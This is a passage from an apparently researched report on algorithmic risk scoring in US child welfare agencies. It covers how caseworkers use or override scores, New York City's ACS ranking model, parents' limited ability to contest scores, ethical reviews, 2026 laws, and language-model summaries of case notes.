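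Otherwise, workers took a score that matched their decision as confirmation. They mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another found such scores "useless", because the team had to decide yes or no. When a score contradicted their decision, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They screened out one child with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the concerns in the file. They said that the tool gave too much weight to the past and, correctly, that it didn't use information from the current report. Some also assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although this model didn't use criminal records.

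Workers in Larimer County also departed from high scores, and the children there seem to have benefited. Only the children's later outcomes, not transcripts, can show whether a team that rejects a score of 19 is using its knowledge well or defending a decision it has already made. The timing of the score may also matter. Teams in Douglas County looked at it after they had reached a first assessment, whereas those in Larimer County saw it before they deliberated. People may find it easier to use new information before they have committed to a view. No trial has tested this, and the workers in Douglas County also knew that researchers were recording them.

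Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a tool for scoring the risk of referrals in December 2021. For technical reasons, the software could show scores in the morning meetings but not the afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals and to send more of the others for a less formal assessment. It did not increase investigations of high-risk referrals. The effects were small and weakened over time, even as more teams used the tool. Workers may have learned from the scores or learned to disregard them.

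This evidence is weaker than evidence from a trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. Because of unreliable time stamps, the researchers couldn't separate the two groups in the period before the launch, so they can't show that the difference began with the tool. The main analysis uses 6,845 of about 130,000 records. In one table, new reports were less common where teams had used the tool, but in another they were more common. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tools used in Allegheny and Larimer counties.

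The display had some effect on decisions. Referrals whose risk was just above the cutoff between orange and red were more likely to be investigated than nearly identical ones just below it. This fits the Douglas County transcripts, in which workers paid attention mainly to extreme scores.

National data are less favourable to screening algorithms than the trials are. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, uses federal records from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted the algorithms. Adoption did not increase investigations, but the share that ended in a finding of maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to hurried workers coming to accept the algorithm's recommendation and doing less analysis of their own. But workers in the Douglas County transcripts hardly ever deferred to the score, and investigations without a finding became rarer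 in Allegheny County. The fall could also reflect changes in how investigators substantiate reports, which are hard to separate from the effect of an algorithm in federal data.

Another national study (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, racial gaps narrowed where agencies used predictive models, but interventions in low-income families may have increased, and later maltreatment assessments did not clearly fall. Many of these models guide investigators after a referral has passed screening, so the results may not hold for counties that use a score at the hotline.

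Haim and Vaithianathan write that a score's effect may fade if workers are free to ignore it, so an agency that wants a lasting effect may have to attach a rule to the score. They suggest investigating high-scoring referrals by default unless the team gives a reason not to. Allegheny County has such a default, and its screening changed most among the referrals the default covers. Larimer County had no default, and the researchers estimated that adding one would have helped little, because workers who had the score had already found most of the children whom a compulsory rule would have caught. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, later harm was far above average when workers did not have the score and close to average when they did.

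## How much a score decides and how families can contest it

Teams in Larimer County could ignore a score, but in Allegheny County some scores determine the decision unless a supervisor intervenes. Other agencies give their results even more force. The table orders the tools by what a worker can do if they disagree with the result.

| Force of the result | Example | Options for a worker who disagrees |
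|---|---|---|
| Information | Scores in Larimer and Douglas counties, and Allegheny scores outside the county's two protocols | Ignore it |
| Default decision | Allegheny's high-risk and low-risk protocols | Ask a supervisor to override it |
| Binding referral | The sex-trafficking checklist, as SaintA used it | Refer the child anyway |
| Binding payment | The CANS supplement for foster parents in Wisconsin | Change the ratings, or request an exceptional payment |

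How binding a score is doesn't match how much is at stake. The payment formula is mandatory but usually changes a payment by a few hundred dollars, while a score that a team is free to ignore can make the team more likely to send an investigator to someone's home.

Workers also keep some discretion when a result is binding, because they can change the inputs. Milwaukee caseworkers who couldn't change a payment changed the ratings used to set it. Allegheny's screeners have little control over the inputs, so they express disagreement mostly through overrides. The override rate is therefore a better measure of disagreement there than it is with a paper form.

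### Allegheny County's two defaults

Allegheny County's software selects a default screening decision in two situations. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the default is to screen out the referral, which means it isn't investigated unless someone objects. The county's Department of Human Services says supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do.

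All other referrals get a score but no default. A family with children aged eight and ten is screened out by default at a score of 12, but at 13 there is no default. There is also no default at 12 if the family has a five-year-old as well. That age limit matches an older rule. Before the tool, screeners could not dismiss a report involving a child of six or under without a "field screen", a check on the child's safety, because most deaths and critical incidents happen in that age group. When the county launched the tool, it limited this requirement to affected children of three and under, home-schooled children, and families on a fourth referral in two years with no investigation.

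Data on overrides are limited. Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" screen-ins in the tool's early period. Clancy's *An Algorithm Is Flagging Black Homes For Child Welfare Investigations* cites an Associated Press figure that workers disagreed with the tool's results a third of the time. That measure is looser because it isn't limited to overrides of default decisions.

Screeners overrode the default for a quarter of referrals, but this is not clear evidence of independence from the tool, because screeners without it had also screened out one in four of the highest-risk referrals. If the two groups of referrals were similar, the default changed very little at first. It seems to have mattered more later, when screeners investigated high-scoring referrals more often than before the launch.

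The county's summary gives no override rate for the low-risk default. Mistakes there are harder to notice, because nobody visits the family.

### The claim that a human always decides

Allegheny County says that screeners and supervisors always have the final say, and under its rules they do. But Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, defended the tool in an Associated Press story republished by the Pulitzer Center by arguing that workers shouldn't have to make 14,000 to 16,000 screening decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". That is an argument for letting the score change some decisions, since the county would have no reason to pay for a tool that changed none.

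People's freedom to decide depends partly on how much effort each choice takes. Accepting a default takes no extra work, but overriding it requires a supervisor's agreement and usually some explanation, and the office makes more than 80 decisions a day. Some screeners were reluctant to make that effort.

Fear of blame probably also gives cautious supervisors a personal reason to let both high-risk and low-risk defaults stand, especially when the default is to investigate. If a child is badly hurt after a supervisor overrode a high-risk default, the file shows who overrode it, whereas if everyone accepted a low-risk default, the file shows that staff followed the protocol.

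Performance targets could add to this. The county announced in 2024 that it planned to give screeners tailored feedback on overrides that improve or weaken performance. A screener who keeps dismissing referrals that end in removal would benefit from knowing it. But if managers review only overrides, a screener who accepts every default never gets negative feedback. Giving feedback on a sample of accepted defaults would correct that. At SaintA, annual appraisals depended partly on submitting the CANS on time, which rewarded speed rather than careful disagreement.

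Human judgment does affect these decisions. Workers in the Colorado and Pennsylvania studies often departed from the scores, sometimes for good reasons, and the racial gap in Allegheny's investigations was smaller than it would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. But an agency that says "a human decides" should be able to report how often people depart from the result, in which direction, and what happened to the children afterwards.

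### New York City's ranking of open investigations

NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes a model that the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses on families it is already investigating. On about the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates the likelihood that each child will be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The investigation's score is that of its highest-scoring child. A quality assurance unit reviews the roughly 3,000 investigations with the highest scores, out of about 50,000 a year.

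ACS calls the target "severe harm", but the definition would include a substantiated finding over a bruise and, if investigators classed the case as neglect, leave out a toddler who nearly died because nobody was watching.

The agency began using the model in 2018, and the public learned little about it until 2025, when a records request produced ACS's internal audit. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reported that the model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls about the child. The model left out race but used geography, which could partly stand in for race, according to the audit.

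The audit also found that the data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", and that the model would be wrong about most of the families it flagged because severe harm is so rare. It supported the model because the model was better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker's drug use, at picking out past cases that ended in harm. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026), a feature strongly opposed to the tools, adds that the audit found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which ACS attributed partly to real differences between the groups.

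The Markup described a model trained on cases from 2013 and 2014. ACS has since retrained it on about 815,000 records from closed investigations from 2012 to 2022. These records cover more than four years in which the model was already choosing cases for review, so they may reflect its influence. The city's disclosure describes the inputs only in general terms, as records of past and current child welfare involvement, so it is unclear whether they still include neighbourhood and mother's age.

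ACS tells neither families nor their lawyers when the model selects a case, and it doesn't show the scores to investigators or to the quality assurance staff. As in Allegheny County, hiding the scores from investigators should keep them from influencing the investigation. This works less well at ACS because the unit takes the highest-ranked cases, so an investigator who knows that can guess that a case ranked high when the unit calls.

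According to Defector, the agency argues that these tools don't need public oversight because they only rank cases for staff to review. But the city's own disclosure rule covers any tool that assists in a decision affecting the public, even if it only ranks cases. The review can have real consequences for a family, because a senior specialist can direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's family court lawyers. It may also help the family, since the unit's stated job is to find gaps in the investigators' work, such as a failure to speak to the child's doctor.

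Nobody knows whether the review protects children. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that the agency had not studied its effect and that designing such an experiment wasn't feasible. A study seems feasible, though. Because the unit can review only 3,000 cases, researchers could compare those ranked just inside the limit with the very similar cases just outside it. The agency could also use a lottery to choose the last few hundred cases it reviews. Hospital records would again provide the best outcome to compare.

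ACS reported five other models for 2025. One helps decide which families receiving its prevention services get one of 100 housing vouchers, by estimating who is likely to apply for a homeless shelter within a year. Another scores children about 100 days after their family starts these services, and managers use the scores to choose which families' planning meetings an ACS specialist should attend. A high score on the first gives a family a chance of help with rent, while a high score on the second brings closer attention from the agency that could remove its children. Both models use the same kind of statistics, so families have good reason to care how a score is used as well as how accurate it is.

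### What a parent can find out and challenge

Parents can contest a score only if they know it exists. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing her office receives from ACS before a hearing suggests that the agency used such a tool. In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County declined to disclose a score in the Hackneys' case, and judges there never see the scores.

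Withholding a score from the court helps parents in one way. A judge who heard that a family scored 20 out of 20 might give that more weight than the evidence, and the parents' lawyer would have to explain base rates in a short hearing. But withholding it also means that nobody tests the score, so parents can dispute the investigator's findings without being able to challenge the score that prompted the investigation.

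Older tools are easier to challenge. A lawyer can ask a worker in court why they marked a drinking problem on the SDM risk form. Foster parents in Wisconsin can check a CANS-based payment by hand and appeal the ratings behind it. But parents whose children might enter foster care usually can't even find out that a model ranked them.

A right to see only the score would help parents little, because a parent told that the score is 18 could not tell what was wrong with it. A list of the records used would be more useful, because the parent might spot a jail booking that belongs to someone with the same name. Even correct records can seem unfair. For example, the model uses past contact with ACS, and Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother, went through two investigations that the agency found to have no basis.

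How much notice can help a family depends on when the score is produced. Allegheny's screeners get the score within hours of a call, before the parents know they have been reported, so an appeal can only come later. New York's model runs after the investigation has begun and the family has met the investigator. ACS could tell families then, but some parents would be frightened and might stop cooperating, which could count against them.

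Aislinn Conrad, a University of Iowa social work researcher who once investigated child abuse reports, argues that families should understand why an algorithm flagged them and be able to contest decisions (study described in Iowa Now, *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues*, 2026). None of the tools described here gives parents both an explanation and a way to contest decisions.

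### The ethical review and the views of affected people

Allegheny County asked for an ethical opinion before it launched the AFST, and its DHS published the resulting analysis by Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill with the tool's technical documents. Dare and Gambrill accepted that meaningful consent was probably impossible, because families often can't refuse to give their data when they need the benefits or treatment that generate it. They thought the tool was still justified because it ran only after someone had called with a concern, which gives some reason to look further, while the birth of a child gives none.

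They also pointed out that screeners could already look up the same records, so the tool gave the county no new access. They acknowledged that this argument depends on whether a diligent screener could have found the information. A screener could have found each record, but the argument is weaker for the tool's result, since no screener could weigh more than a hundred variables in their head. Their reasoning about consent wouldn't cover Hello Baby, the county's later model for families with newborns, which has to be justified instead on the grounds that it is voluntary.

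Dare and Gambrill insisted on comparing the tool's errors with those made in screening without it. They noted that a mandatory home visit after a high score would give a professional the chance to correct the model. From the county's side the visit is a safeguard, but the visit itself harms a family that the model has wrongly flagged.

Their answer on race depends on the same point. They compared the tool with software that sends police to stop young Black men because police have stopped them before. They argued that a biased score matters less if the response to it is supportive, because a child protection visit can establish a family's real situation and lead to help, while more police stops do nothing to prevent future stops. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how the agency treats families, which a review of the software could not settle.

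The county wrote a response to the analysis and went ahead with the tool. It followed the advice to restrict who sees the score, but it did less well on training. Dare and Gambrill wanted everyone who used the scores to understand how they can go wrong, but screeners interviewed several years later didn't know which data the tool used. In 2024 the county still listed a training module on the science of the tool as a future task.

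Stapleton and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people affected by or working in the child welfare system, including parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit managers. Participants were mostly negative about the models. They thought the models widened surveillance by agencies that punish families instead of supporting them, and they objected to the use of ZIP codes and demographic data. They wanted affected families to have more say and the money spent on the models to go to families instead.

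In its summary of the study, Allegheny County DHS responds that these concerns "did not appear justified", and that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence that such tools narrow racial gaps. Some participants were complaining about child welfare in general, but the first version of the tool did use the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. Evidence about racial gaps also doesn't address the objection that the county should spend the money on rent. The participants' accounts matter for Dare and Gambrill's argument too, because if parents experience a visit as punishment, it is harder to claim that a mistaken high score does them little harm.

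Thirty-five people can't represent everyone the county has scored, and people who agree to discuss such a tool may have stronger views than most. Moon and colleagues report that participants in other workshops similarly complained that the models measure families' deficits and leave out their strengths.

### Rules in force in 2026

New York shows how unsettled the law is. Its LOADinG Act, signed in December 2024, originally required state agencies to have meaningful human review of certain automated decisions and to assess the effects of the systems they used. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that the legislature removed both requirements in February 2025. Governor Hochul signed a broader act in December 2025. Bill text published by the New York State Senate defines an automated tool as software that can "automate, support, or replace" human decisions, so an agency could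 not easily avoid coverage by saying that its staff make the decisions.

A further amendment in February 2026 repealed the new article on government decisions but kept the protections for public employees and extended them to local government, according to the timeline in the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*. The law now protects caseworkers from losing their jobs to software more than it protects families the software has ranked. A separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to tell people when they use such a tool on them and to let them contest the decision. It was still a bill when The Markup described it in 2025.

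New York City has gone further than the state by requiring its agencies to publish a yearly list of their algorithmic tools, which is how the public first learned of the ACS model. The latest list has 86 tools from 19 agencies. It labels the automatic captions in one agency's Zoom meetings "fully autonomous" and the model that picks families for review "informative", so the labels are a poor guide to what is at stake.

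In November 2025 the New York City Council passed three bills that create an office to audit agencies' tools and investigate complaints, set standards for fairness testing, and require the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed (New York City Council, *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office Other AI Initiatives*, 2025). The summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) also describes a public platform where people can ask about a particular tool. These measures could give parents their first formal way to complain about the ACS model.

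The office was due by June 2026. By late August the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The same article reports that a follow-up audit by the state comptroller found the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for handling public concerns. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had also not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

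California requires its state agencies to report "high-risk" automated systems every year. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they listed none in 2025 and six in 2026. The increase probably reflects a change in reporting more than a change in the technology. The inventory covers state agencies, so it excludes Los Angeles County's model. The state's planned CANS payment tiers may be a better candidate for the inventory once they take effect.

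The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't govern American agencies, has a list of high-risk systems that includes those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A formula like Wisconsin's might fall into this category, but the list doesn't mention screening child abuse reports.

### Language models and the case file

Agencies have also begun to use language models, which process text instead of computing a risk score. Caseworkers write long notes on every family, and a colleague who takes over a case may have to read hundreds of pages. Moon and colleagues analysed notes from a Canadian agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it longer than necessary. They used a model that could run locally because the notes were so sensitive. In February 2026, Iowa's health and human services department joined with Google to build VISION,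 an information system that uses AI to manage child welfare cases and data.

A summary ranks lowest in the table because it only provides information, but it can reach more people than a score. An agency can hide a score from investigators, whereas it would have little reason to buy summaries its caseworkers couldn't see. Suppose a caseworker writes that a mother "claims" she missed two visits because of her shifts and seemed defensive on the phone. A model condenses six months of such notes into "mother has been inconsistent with visits and resistant to engagement". The next caseworker reads that line before meeting her and may repeat it in a report to the court. The summary has turned the first caseworker's doubt about her explanation into a statement about her character, and it no longer mentions her shifts.

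An agency can count how often supervisors override a default, and an auditor can test scores for differences between groups, but finding a slanted sentence in a summary requires someone to compare it with the notes. People summarise files badly too, and a language model may well be more thorough than a tired caseworker. New York's planning department uses language models to summarise residents' comments on neighbourhood plans, and the summaries cite the original comments so that staff can check them before publication. Child welfare agencies could ask for the same, and could let parents read and correct the summary, which would be far easier for them than contesting a probability.
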